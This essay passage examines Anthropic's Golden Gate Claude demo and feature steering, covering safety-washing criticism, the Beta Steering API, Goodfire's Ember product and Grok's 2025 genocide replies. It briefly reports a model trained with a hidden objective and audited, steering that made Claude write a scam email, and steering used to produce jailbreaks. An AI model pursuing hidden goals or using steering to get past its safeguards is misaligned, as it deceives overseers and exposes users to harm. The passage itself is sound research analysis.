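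The comparison has limits. The brain statements in these experiments were irrelevant by design, whereas amplifying the feature did cause Claude to talk about the bridge. The paper also gives separate evidence of what the feature responds to. In addition, the participants read short texts rather than using a chatbot, and spending an afternoon with one that put seawater in its recipes might make people less trusting of AI.

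No published study appears to have measured how Golden Gate Claude affected its audience's beliefs. Researchers could have randomly assigned volunteers to read the announcement, talk to the chatbot or do both. They could then have asked the volunteers whether Anthropic had used a prompt, roughly how much of the model its researchers could explain, and how far they would trust a company that offered to remove a dangerous behaviour in the same way. Instead, the evidence about understanding and confidence comes from people who chose to write about the chatbot, and they probably knew more about AI than the average visitor.

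### Grok and the memory of the bridge

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Commentators used Golden Gate Claude, by then a year old, to explain Grok's behaviour.

Some writers compared Grok with Golden Gate Claude carefully. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl discussed fine-tuning as one possible cause, and said that xAI could also have altered Grok in a way that made it seem obsessed, much as Anthropic had done to Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge. He added that nobody would do this by accident. NZCity described Golden Gate Claude as one of the better-known examples of how developers can manipulate a chatbot by means other than its system prompt.

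Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* contrasted Golden Gate Claude with Grok. It reported that xAI had essentially confirmed that someone changed Grok's system prompt to tell it to take the genocide narrative seriously. Editing a prompt is a quick way to change a chatbot's output for anyone who doesn't care what else it affects, and Platformer presented Anthropic's method as a more controlled alternative.

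The resemblance misled others. In *Bluesky Thread* on 14 May, Kellogg (2025) linked to Anthropic's announcement, called the behaviour "almost identical" and wrote that there was "no other reasonable explanation" for Grok's obsession. He had seen steering produce an obsessive chatbot, so he took obsession as a sign of steering. If xAI's account is correct, he had ruled out the right explanation. Like visitors to claude.ai, he could not tell a steered model from a prompted one by reading its answers.

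Carrigan (2025) was also immediately reminded of Golden Gate Claude, which he remembered as a model whose "weights" for the bridge Anthropic had increased. Willison had used the same word in May 2024, but he wrote of boosting the weight of features "during inference", meaning while the model runs, so it was clear enough that he didn't mean the permanent numbers set in training. Carrigan left out that qualification. The Grok reply that prompted his comparison also contained a clue to a different cause, the claim that Grok had been "instructed to accept" the genocide as real. The claim was not proof, but xAI later blamed an instruction.

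## Recruitment, reputation and the charge of safety-washing

Commentators still remembered Golden Gate Claude a year after it closed, and a company can benefit from being remembered even by people who only vaguely understand features. Researchers might apply for jobs there, and customers and officials might believe that it takes safety seriously. An economist would ask whether the chatbot was a signal, meaning an observable act that informs others about a hidden quality. A signal is credible to the extent that those who lack the quality would find it expensive or difficult to imitate.

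### Why a signal has to cost something

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some workers will produce 1 unit of value for an employer and others 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this model, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the others 0.5.

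Suppose employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to pay 1.5 for the education to raise their wage by 1, so they don't get it. A more productive worker would pay only 0.75 for the same raise, so they do. Employers then find that educated workers are more productive, and have no reason to change the offer. If education cost everyone 0.5 a unit, all the workers would get it, and employers couldn't use it to tell who was more productive.

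The same arithmetic applies to AI companies. Suppose a reputation for taking safety seriously is worth 10 to any of them (these figures are invented). An odd chatbot that runs for a day costs 1, so every company would release one, whatever its priorities. A research programme costs 15. A company that wants the knowledge for its own sake values the findings at 9, so its net cost is 6, which is less than the reputation is worth. A company that only wants the reputation would spend 15 to gain 10, so it would not run the programme.

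But the signal stops working if the research is likely to make money. If both companies expect to earn 7 from products based on it, the programme's net cost to the second company is only 8, so that company will run it too for the reputation.

### A day of chatbot and years of research

Golden Gate Claude was easy to imitate. A rival could have written a system prompt in an afternoon that produced much the same conversations, and visitors would have struggled to tell the difference. Anthropic risked some embarrassment by putting a deliberately impaired model on its website, but the warning notice and the short run kept the risk small. A rival would have needed longer to produce a dictionary of millions of features from a commercial model, or a paper about it that specialists could pick apart. In Spence's model, employers can see a degree on an application, but few customers or officials were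 going to read *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and the chatbot drew attention to the research in it.

Amodei has offered the research as a signal in almost these terms. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the council's president, Mike Froman, said a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission "all marketing" and asked for examples. Amodei first cited interpretability. He said it had no commercial value for the first four years Anthropic worked on it, and that some was only now in prospect. He said the company had still kept a team on it despite fierce competition, and had published all of the team's work.

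Those four years include May 2024, when Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, so on Amodei's account the research behind it had no commercial value yet. Anthropic's news page lists the chatbot under "Product" and the company's summary of the paper under "Interpretability", but the "Product" label is weak evidence that Anthropic planned to sell anything.

Amodei had an obvious interest in making the claim, and the claim leaves out indirect returns. In Spence's model, education raises wages only through what employers infer from it. Research that leads to no products can similarly bring a company recruits and goodwill through what people infer from it. The lack of revenue is therefore evidence that Anthropic bore a cost, but it doesn't show why.

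The cost may also have been modest for a company of Anthropic's size. The interpretability team had 17 people in April 2024, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of research notes. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, a job advertisement available in January 2026, lists a salary range of $315,000 to $560,000. At the middle of that range, 17 people would cost about $7.4 million a year, before equity and computing. Amodei told the council that the industry was reaching the point where a single model costs between $100 million and $10 billion to train. A large rival could easily afford such a team. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both did some interpretability research, so Anthropic's work distinguished it less clearly from its main competitors than from companies that did none.

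### Recruiting for a field with about fifty jobs

Anthropic wanted recruits when it released the chatbot. In the April 2024 notes, Chris Olah, Josh Batson and three colleagues estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks in detail. Their own team held about a third of them. They had hired ten people in 2023, expected to grow substantially into 2025, and invited readers to apply. An older advertisement, also titled *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, described a plan to hire a few people over two or three months and then slow down while the team settled. Because the team was already expanding before the chatbot's release, its growth after May 2024 is not evidence that the chatbot attracted anyone.

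Companies have long used open research to attract scientists. Diana Hicks argued in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character of Knowledge* (1995) that companies publish partly to show outsiders expertise they couldn't otherwise see, which helps the companies find collaborators and staff. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared the job offers each biologist had received. Companies that let scientists publish tended to offer the same person less money, which suggests that many scientists will give up some income for the chance to publish. Comparing offers to the same person is necessary because companies that allow publishing may also attract better scientists, who could earn more anywhere. Sauermann and Roach later surveyed PhD students for *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014) and found that the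 students varied widely in how much extra pay they would want in return for giving up publishing.

If researchers are attracted by the chance to publish under their own names, a paper is a better advertisement than a chatbot because it shows that Anthropic allows this. Anthropic lists communicating results publicly as part of its research scientist job, and it wants applicants who like writing up their results "even when they're null". The salary gives little reason to think that Anthropic was relying on researchers to accept low pay. But without knowing what other offers these researchers had, we can't tell whether they gave anything up.

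Anthropic also used the chatbot in recruiting. *Interpretability Research Engineer*, a summary of an Anthropic advertisement on the careers site Taro from about March 2025, lists Golden Gate Claude among the team's recent achievements. Anthropic has also told prospective engineers that they might build a system for steering models at scale, which it likened to Golden Gate Claude but for safety research. The January 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* does not mention the chatbot by name, but refers applicants to the paper and to a *Hard Fork* discussion of the team's work.

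Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most open recruitment appeal in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He recalled Golden Gate Claude as the most memorable result of altering features. He wrote that it was an ideal time to join the field, encouraged neuroscientists in particular, and mentioned that Anthropic's team had open positions. His main argument was about safety. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI that could reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years, but worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

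In the same essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially to create a "unique advantage", especially in industries where customers value an explanation for a decision. In mortgage lending, for example, the law can require one. He added that competitors who didn't want Anthropic to have this advantage should invest more in interpretability themselves. A company interested only in hiring would be unlikely to urge its rivals to compete for the same few specialists. But if interpretability is about to become profitable, outsiders can infer less about a company's interest in safety from its investment in the field, because a company with no such interest would invest too.

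These documents are good evidence that Anthropic meant its research to attract people, and some evidence that it meant the chatbot to do so. There is very little evidence about whether the chatbot attracted anyone. Ameisen told Latent Space that he had followed interpretability from a distance while fine-tuning Anthropic's production models, and praised the field's "often beautiful papers". He moved to the interpretability team as his fascination grew and the models improved. He was already a co-author of the May 2024 paper, so the chatbot cannot have persuaded him to move.

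One outsider does credit a steering demonstration with drawing his interest, though it was another company's. In *Why I've been paying attention to interpretability*, Sharda recalls coming across a demo by the interpretability company Goodfire in late 2025. Steering a model by its internal features looked to him like the neuroanatomy he had studied in medical school. He contacted Goodfire and met one of its founders that December. A demonstration could plausibly lead to a hire this way, but interest is only the first step.

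Application numbers for Anthropic's team before and after 23 May 2024 would be better evidence, although the paper came out the same week and its effect would be hard to separate from the chatbot's. Anthropic could also ask its recruits what first interested them. No such figures appear to be public.

### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, suspected that the main purpose of the research might be reputation. In *EIS XIII*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 21 May 2024, he wrote that Anthropic's recent approach to interpretability "might be better explained by safety washing than practical safety work" (scasper, 2024). He was writing about the paper and its publicity, as Golden Gate Claude opened two days later.

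On 5 May he had made ten predictions about what the paper would do, each with a probability p. When the paper came out, he gave it 1 − p points for each predicted thing it did and −p points for each it did not.

| What Casper predicted | Probability | Did the paper do it? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people judge by eye whether the inputs that activate a feature belong together | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
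| Edit the model in ways chosen because the features make them easy | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| Give a hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tune through the autoencoder and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Restrict a model to what its intended use requires | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
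| Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detect abnormal inputs without having seen examples | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Train a model to withstand harmful changes to its features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model by hand | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Total | | | −0.74 |

The score is the number of things the paper did minus the number Casper expected. His probabilities add up to 3.74 and he counted three successes, which is a small shortfall. If the predictions were independent, his probabilities gave the paper about a one in three chance of doing none of the last seven things, and the chance would be higher if they tended to succeed or fail together. The paper did everything he thought more likely than not and nothing else on his list, so one could also read the table as a sign that he forecast well.

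The pattern in the table supports his complaint better than the total does. Researchers can do the first three things with examples they choose themselves. Most of the other seven require features to perform a task set in advance, or to perform it better than an existing method.

### The case for safety-washing

Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" and thought autoencoders might well provide useful clues about models. His main objection was that Anthropic kept publishing selected examples and what he called streetlight demos. The name comes from the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. In these demos, researchers first see which features their method has found, then choose an edit that suits those features. Casper wanted Anthropic to start with a practical problem and show that features solved it better than other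 techniques did. He noted that critics of interpretability had been asking for this for most of a decade.

He also thought that the paper oversold its results. For example, he considered the sentence "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" a motte-and-bailey claim, one that implies something ambitious but can be defended as something modest. The sentence is true if it means that some of the features are interpretable, but a hurried reader might take it to mean that large models are now interpretable. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a generally admiring set of notes, raises a similar worry about individual labels, warning that a name like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives "a false sense of security".

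Casper criticised the paper for leaving out earlier research on interpretability illusions, particularly a 2021 paper by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. They had found that a neuron in BERT, an older language model, could seem to represent one concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Anthropic's labels might be wrong in the same way, because they also came from passages in a particular body of text. Casper argued that peer reviewers would normally catch such omissions, but Anthropic did not take part in peer review.

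He also complained that with every new paper, Anthropic and its employees posted that they had made groundbreaking progress and that more remained to be done. He suspected that the company had arranged for the New York Times to publish its article alongside the paper, though he credited the newspaper with covering the limitations. He thought this style of promotion had contributed to exaggerated claims elsewhere, including the claim in the policy submission that the black-box problem had been resolved.

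Casper was "starting to wonder" how far Anthropic's team was doing practical safety work and how far it was trying to "score points in social media, news, and government", though he did not say its motives were insincere. He later described Golden Gate Claude as an impressive piece of streetlight editing, and wished that Anthropic had tried to make a model unlearn something instead. Choosing some dangerous knowledge to remove before looking at the dictionary would have been a harder test than amplifying a bridge that the dictionary happened to represent clearly.

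### What the commenters replied

Chris Leong gave the main defence of the paper in the comments under Casper's post. He thought it was important to know whether the technique worked on large models, since people could have argued beforehand that it would do better or worse. Independent researchers could run some of the experiments Casper wanted, but not this one. This is a strong reply to the charge that the paper achieved little, but it doesn't answer the complaint about how Anthropic described the achievement.

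Leong also argued that eye-catching results build excitement for interpretability research. With perhaps 50 full-time jobs in the field, a little excitement could make a difference. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought people systematically overrated this team's work and that less excitement about it might be preferable, because one of the field's main aims is to test for subtle and dangerous failures. Greenblatt's point seems more important for a safety technique. Enthusiasm may bring people into the field, but those who arrive believing that a method works are less likely to look hard for cases where it doesn't.

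Cody Rushing argued that Anthropic had been clear about how much remained to be done, though he still thought the company overstated how useful interpretability was. Casper called such points "basically fair" but said somebody had to ask where the public's misconceptions came from. He expected that the paper's broad claims had contributed.

The paper supports Rushing. In the introduction, Templeton and colleagues call the research very preliminary and warn against reading too much into the existence of features for deception or power-seeking, since a model can know about lies without telling any. Tom Henighan, the paper's corresponding author, had gone further in notes that Anthropic published a month earlier. He compared the superposition hypothesis to caloric theory, which treated heat as a weightless fluid, and said the hypothesis might well turn out to be wrong but could still be useful.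 Casper was worried about readers outside the field, and few of them would have read either document closely.

Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, asked why the paper's steering examples did not count as a practical result. Casper answered that they were a proof of concept, but that he wanted an experiment that fixed a list of edits in advance and compared features with fine-tuning and other methods. He admitted that the comparison would be awkward because an autoencoder requires so much computing before the first edit. Aaron Scher suggested that Anthropic could have run a simpler test by clamping its feature for sycophantic praise and measuring the effect on a sycophancy benchmark.

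The argument did not stop the two sides from working together. Casper, Nanda and Anthropic's Batson and Lindsey all co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's unsolved problems published the following January.

### Whether the work became useful

Leong had said he would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on evaluating how robust its approach was. Five months later, Durmus and colleagues published their tests of steering and its side effects. This counts against the charge of safety-washing. Publishing such results could also earn Anthropic a reputation for candour, but a company that cared mainly about appearances would have had little reason to look for side effects, or to publish them so soon after a popular demonstration.

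In March 2025, Anthropic came closer to the kind of experiment Casper wanted with *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The teams were not told the objective, so they could not start from a convenient feature. Three of them found it. But they also attacked the model with unusual prompts and analysed its training data, so their success does not establish that features did better than these other methods.

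Later researchers compared the tools more directly by building 56 models with hidden behaviours and having AI agents investigate them with 13 sets of tools. The agents succeeded most often with tools that did not require access to the models' internals. Interpretability tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, but tools that helped on those models often made the agents do worse on harder ones. On this evidence, features can contribute to an audit without being competitive in Casper's sense.

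Mowshowitz had meanwhile turned Casper's list into a bet on the prediction site Manifold. In *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, he asked whether researchers would achieve eight of the ten by 26 May 2025 on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The answer was no. Since the paper had already achieved three, researchers managed fewer than five of the other seven. Eight was a demanding target for one year, and missing it is compatible with some useful progress.

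Nanda, who had defended Anthropic over the policy submission, later drew a distinction that helps to explain these mixed results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said autoencoders were "pretty great" for suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is happening in a model, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. In both AxBench and Golden Gate Claude, researchers already knew the concept.

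Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed how much such defeats show. In an exchange about Google DeepMind's negative results, he argued that even a perfect decomposition of a model's activations into concepts might not produce classifiers much better than those trained directly on the activations. If he is right, a dictionary of features could describe a model accurately and still lose most of the comparisons Casper had in mind. Those losses would still count against its usefulness for safety, though not against its quality as science.

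Casper's demand has since become common. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues describe growing concern that much interpretability research has had no practical impact, and propose judging it by whether it enables concrete decisions outside the field. Amodei had already conceded in 2025 that there was still a gap between "abstract theory" and "practical value".

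## Steering previews as tests of a product

A company can test whether a technique has practical value by letting customers try it. Such a product test needs users with real tasks, because people who are only playing with a tool can't say whether it would help them at work. The company also has to collect their feedback, and that feedback has to affect a decision, such as whether to release the product, change it or drop it.

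Publicity can look much like a product test. It may let people try something and hint that it will one day be for sale, but the company learns little beyond how many people are interested.

By this standard, Golden Gate Claude was publicity. Visitors could bring real tasks to the chatbot, but Anthropic had amplified a feature that would help with hardly any of them. The announcement did not ask visitors for reports or mention any decision that depended on their reaction. The reaction may still have influenced the company, which within five weeks was letting a few outside developers adjust features themselves.

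### Anthropic's Beta Steering API

Developers applied through an online form for access to Anthropic's Beta Steering API (application programming interface), which would let their own software send requests to Claude and adjust a subset of its features. Testers would also receive documentation and example code. Depending on demand, they might get a Slack channel where they could talk to Anthropic's staff and to one another. Anthropic did not expect to have room for everyone, so it asked applicants to explain who they were and what they planned to do.

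Testers agreed not to use the API in production systems or in apps for their own customers, and not to use steering to cause harm or "bypass Claude's ethical training". They also accepted that Anthropic might monitor what they did. Anthropic could change or end the service at any time and revoke anyone's access for any reason. It offered no payment and told testers that their participation would not be confidential. It asked for feedback on the API's design and encouraged testers to share what they built and tag the company.

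This was much closer to a product test than the chatbot was, since Anthropic wanted to know what applicants would use steering for and asked them how it went. But the ban on production use meant testers could build only prototypes. A developer might find that a feature made Claude more concise in twenty trial conversations and still not know whether it would work for thousands of customers. Anthropic's request for public posts suggests it wanted publicity from the preview as well as feedback. It got some publicity from The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*, a news report that repeated the main terms of the form.

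The form is undated, but Anthropic's head of developer relations mentioned the API in a conference talk on 27 June 2024, Albert (2024), *What's new from Anthropic and what's next*. The date follows from the newsletter issue *ALL of AI Engineering in One Place*, which says the conference ran from 25 to 27 June, and from Albert's closing remark telling the audience to enjoy the last day. He brought up the API right after reminding the audience of Golden Gate Claude, which he called a "fan favorite". He said "a few beta testers" were experimenting with the API and that he hoped to offer it to more developers "in the very near future".

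No wider release seems to have followed. Anthropic's first developer newsletter, from about July 2024, listed longer outputs, tools for writing prompts and cost dashboards, but not the steering API. This is weak evidence by itself, since a company might not advertise a small experiment to all its customers. In October, Anthropic published the tests that led it to doubt whether steering was reliable yet. Those results would have been a good reason to stop, but no public source connects them to what happened to the API.

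Anthropic does not appear to have said when the preview ended or what it learned from it. No tester appears to have published a detailed account either, even though Anthropic had encouraged them to share their work. There may have been very few testers, or they may have built little that they wanted to show.

Anthropic also described steering to businesses in an undated information sheet, *Unlocking AI understanding*. It used Golden Gate Claude to illustrate the technique, then listed possible benefits for enterprises. Under the first, "Enhanced Control", it wrote that it might be able to develop ways to control a model's output more precisely than prompt engineering allows, giving businesses the control they need to deploy AI securely. Under "Regulatory Readiness", it raised the possibility of an audit trail for how a model had produced an output, and mentioned financial services as an industry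 where this would matter.

Anthropic hedged most of these benefits and admitted that there was "a lot to do" before the techniques would be practical. The sheet contains no product name, price, date or request for feedback. It ends by inviting companies to explore how interpretability could help their AI strategy. The sheet is publicity for a product that did not exist, with the chatbot as its main example.

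### Goodfire's Llama preview

Goodfire, the company that made the Llama 3.3 70B autoencoder on Neuronpedia, tried to build a business on features. In September 2024, it opened a web preview where visitors could chat with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and adjust its features. Goodfire used attribution to estimate which features had contributed most to an answer and offered those to visitors, so they didn't have to search the whole dictionary. It limited each adjustment, in either direction, to the highest activity it had recorded for the feature, a much narrower range than in Anthropic's bridge experiment.

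Goodfire wrote in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that it wanted people to play with the preview and learn what interpretability techniques "can and cannot do". It complained that most interpretability research had appeared only in papers or on websites for browsing features, and argued that people need to use a technology to understand it in detail. The preview could measure demand as well as explain the techniques to the public, because Goodfire was also developing a toolkit for developers and invited visitors to join a waiting list.

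Goodfire reported several problems that would matter to a paying customer. Some features were easy to steer with, while other similar-looking ones had little or no effect. The company guessed that the model spread some features across several layers, so an autoencoder that read only layer 19 would capture just part of them. Many of the most influential features also had poor labels. These features were often active on punctuation or on special markers in the conversation, and Claude, which wrote the labels, tended to describe the punctuation and miss the information the model was storing there.

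Turning a behaviour down was also harder than turning it up, because the dictionary often contained several near-copies of a feature. The autoencoder's training penalty adds up the activities of all the features, so two copies at a strength of 0.5 incur the same penalty as one at a strength of 1, and the penalty does not favour merging them. Goodfire found that raising one copy was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing it frequently meant lowering more than one. This is awkward for a commercial control, because businesses often want to prevent a behaviour.

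Two months later, Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* made a much more confident case. Goodfire said it had been working with customers who had problems they could not solve by prompting or fine-tuning alone. For example, a business with ten groups of customers could set the conciseness and technical detail for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts. Users could choose their own preferences with sliders. A customer service agent could speak in a company's brand voice and offer a bigger discount when the model detected that the customer was angry.

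These are a vendor's claims about its own technology, and Goodfire did not name the customers. Goodfire mainly argued that a developer can set a feature to any strength, whereas a prompt forces a choice between, say, concise and not concise. But a prompt can ask for an answer of about 50 words, or about 80. A developer also doesn't need ten prompts for ten groups of customers, because one template can be filled in with each group's preferences. Albert had shown such templates in Anthropic's developer console in the same talk where he mentioned the steering API. Goodfire charted how average answer length changed with steering strength, but it did not report a comparison with prompting.

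Goodfire acknowledged that developers would still need to write a careful prompt, and said that anyone who wanted to teach a model new information should fine-tune it.

### Ember and what its customers used

On 23 December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, an API that let developers work with the features of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire named as early users the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Haize Labs, which tests AI systems for weaknesses. It said its partners were using Ember to improve results on safety benchmarks, extract knowledge from scientific models and investigate how models handle personal information. Only the first of these uses clearly involves steering a model.

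Ember's Auto Steer function took a short description of the behaviour a developer wanted and found suitable features and steering strengths. Developers no longer had to rely on feature labels, but steering became less distinct from prompting because they were again writing a prompt.

Goodfire was particularly excited about preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. It built a version of Llama that turned up a feature for refusal when it detected signs of a jailbreak. Based on its own test, Goodfire claimed that this made the model drastically more robust without affecting performance, speed or cost. In April 2025, Goodfire added a note that called its work on the two Llama models an early application and a "demo use case", and said Ember had since become a more general platform.

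Another Goodfire experiment from around the time of the launch is a reason for caution about such claims. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the researchers asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising a feature that made it talk like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, the answer had a few touches of pirate speech, and by about 0.5 the style had changed completely. At 0.6, most of the facts were still correct, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong, and the model had begun giving quantities in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false. Goodfire did not know how steering had damaged the model's recall.

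The researchers had asked Claude to score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and piracy, but not for accuracy, so it still gave a high score at 1.4. One feature and one question can't establish how often this happens. But a company that steered a chatbot toward its brand voice and tested only the voice could easily miss that the chatbot was now getting the company's prices wrong.

Goodfire also found that smaller dictionaries with fewer active features worked better for steering, while larger ones were likely to be better for classifying text. A company that wanted to offer both steering and classification might therefore have to train and maintain separate autoencoders for the same model.

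At a conference in 2025, Mark Bissell of Goodfire demonstrated Ember by asking a Llama model to keep his email address confidential. The model agreed, then gave him the address when he asked. According to the write-up of the talk, Bissell (2025), *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, he then raised a feature for sensitive information by about 60 per cent, and the model refused. Steering therefore fixed a real prompting failure at least once.

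Bissell's most commercial example was a chatbot that recommended Coca-Cola. Ember monitored a feature for beverages and consumer brands while the model answered a question about what to drink with pizza. When the feature became active, the software inserted a written instruction to recommend Coca-Cola's drinks. The feature served as the trigger, but the written instruction changed the answer. Bissell offered this as an illustration and did not claim that Coca-Cola used it.

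The customers he named also used Ember mainly to detect or investigate behaviour. Haize Labs used it for red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Rakuten used it to find personal information in several languages, which did not require turning any feature up or down. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said in Latent Space's February 2026 interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that the system checked all of Rakuten's user queries every day so that the retailer would not pass private data to other companies. Rakuten needed to identify the exact tokens to remove, in both English and Japanese, and Goodfire could not train the detector on real customers' data.

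### The withdrawal

Goodfire had money and publicity. In April 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it had raised $50 million from investors that included Anthropic. Later that year, Goodfire's *Customer Stories* advertised that businesses already used Ember in production. But in February 2026, the company added a notice to its older posts saying that it had deprecated its autoencoder demo and API. Deprecation usually means that a company no longer supports a service and has closed it or plans to.

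The notice gives no reason. Deng came closest to giving one in the interview that month. She said Goodfire had tried steering with its first API and realised that it "still fell short" of prompting and fine-tuning, so its researchers had gone "back to the drawing board". She also said the company wanted steering to be useful for more than changing a model's style. When the hosts asked about commercial uses, she said it was "not clear what the product is at the end of the day", though she thought being able to adapt a model quickly was clearly valuable.

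Goodfire had just announced a further $150 million in funding, so Deng had an interest in presenting the old approach as a step towards a better one. Her admission is still more credible than the company's earlier claims, because vendors rarely gain by saying that their product performed worse than a free alternative. It also agrees with AxBench's independent results.

Ember was the fullest product test of steering that any company has publicly described. Its users had commercial tasks, Goodfire's researchers talked to customers, and the company changed its plans after steering fell short. Adjusting features to steer the model worked badly, while detection worked better. The claim that poor steering caused Ember's withdrawal is still an inference, since Goodfire may also have wanted to stop maintaining an old service while it built a new one.

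By mid-2026, Goodfire was advertising Silico, a platform for what it calls intentional model design. It says customers can use Silico to see what a model has learned, find undesired behaviour and make "targeted interventions". These may include steering, but the description is aimed at people who build models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview with two of Goodfire's founders, describes a shift away from sparse autoencoders. One of the company's newer projects trains a model to make fewer false statements, using probes (simple classifiers that read the model's activations) to guide the training.

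Developers can still use Goodfire's features without its API because the company released the autoencoders for both Llama models (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Neuronpedia hosts one of them.

No leading commercial model on general sale in late 2026 appears to let customers adjust its internal features. The entries for 22 to 28 October in Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude API cover larger requests, Slack settings and access through Google Cloud, but not control over features. A company could still be offering such control privately to large customers. Public steering demonstrations have continued. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes a model that can connect any topic to expense management. If someone asks about the weather, it compares changing temperatures to changing reimbursement cycles. The demonstration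 is also good advertising for Ramp, which sells expense management software.

### Why customers did not get a dial

The best-documented explanation is that prompts work better than steering, as Deng said, and cost less. In June 2024, Albert gave the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $3 per million input tokens. At that price, giving the model a million requests, each with a 70-token instruction to be brief and friendly, would add $210 to the bill (70 × $3). A steering service would have to cost less than that, and according to Goodfire itself, customers would still need a prompt.

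Bissell said some of his colleagues had found a way to predict how many examples in a prompt would have the same effect as a given amount of steering. Deng called the two methods formally equivalent "in the limit", but one of the hosts pointed out that steering usually changes only one layer or a few, so the match is not exact in practice. To the extent that the equivalence holds, customers have little reason to pay for steering when they could write examples instead.

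Misleading labels are also well documented. Goodfire reported the problem in its first preview, and in October 2024 Anthropic measured side effects that the labels did not predict. These sources don't show whether customers gave up because of the problem. It is reasonable to infer that they did, because a customer who turns up "conciseness" and gets no change, or gets shorter answers with wrong facts, has to test every feature before using it. That is about as much trouble as endlessly adjusting prompts, which Goodfire had promised to end.

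The cost of running a steered model is a weaker explanation, and none of these companies gave it as a reason. Clamping a feature adds very little computation. In a model with 70 billion weights, producing a token takes about 140 billion operations. If its activations have 8,192 dimensions, computing one feature's activity and adding the right multiple of its direction takes about 33,000 more. Displaying every active feature would take more computation, because the encoder would have to compute all of them, but customers wouldn't need this display once they had chosen a setting.

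The larger costs probably come from preparing and maintaining the service, because each new model needs its own autoencoder, labels and tests. Albert announced the steering API's trial a week after Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the published features came from Claude 3 Sonnet. He also advised developers to expect smarter and cheaper models within months. Goodfire had noticed that its customers preferred switching quickly to new models over spending resources on fine-tuning old ones, and saw this as a point in favour of steering. It could equally be a point against, because a customer who switches can try an existing prompt on the new model but has to wait for someone to find the features again.

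A provider also needs to run the model itself, or persuade whoever runs it to allow changes to the activations. During the Latent Space interview, Bissell steered Kimi K2, a Chinese open model with about a trillion parameters, while it was looking for a bug in some code. Goodfire hosted its own copy, and he said the model could run on eight GPUs. The model switched to Gen Z slang but could still use its coding tools. Bissell called the demo "pretty fragile behind the scenes". It showed that steering a very large model is possible, but a customer who wanted slang could have simply prompted the model for it.

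Golden Gate Claude may have made steering harder to sell. One of the podcast's hosts, Shawn Wang, said the public image of steering was making a model love the Golden Gate Bridge or talk like Gen Z, and that getting from there to a legal expert seemed "a huge stretch". This is one person's impression, but a demonstration that makes a technique known for producing nonsense could plausibly attract researchers and put off buyers.

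The remaining explanation is that a feature dial could weaken a model's safeguards. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a scam email under steering, and Goodfire and Haize Labs showed that steering could help produce jailbreaks. As a precaution, Anthropic offered testers only a subset of features and reserved the right to monitor them. According to its policy statement, McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, Goodfire removed features connected with harmful content, filtered what users sent and received, and considered requests from safety researchers for access to the removed features.

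Goodfire removed about 30 per cent of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5 per cent of those for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, so they overstate how many seemed dangerous. A company can easily remove features with harmful labels, but the more serious difficulty is that a feature with a harmless label may still have harmful effects. To be confident in the remaining features, the company would have to test each one at different strengths and in combination with others, since customers could adjust several at once.

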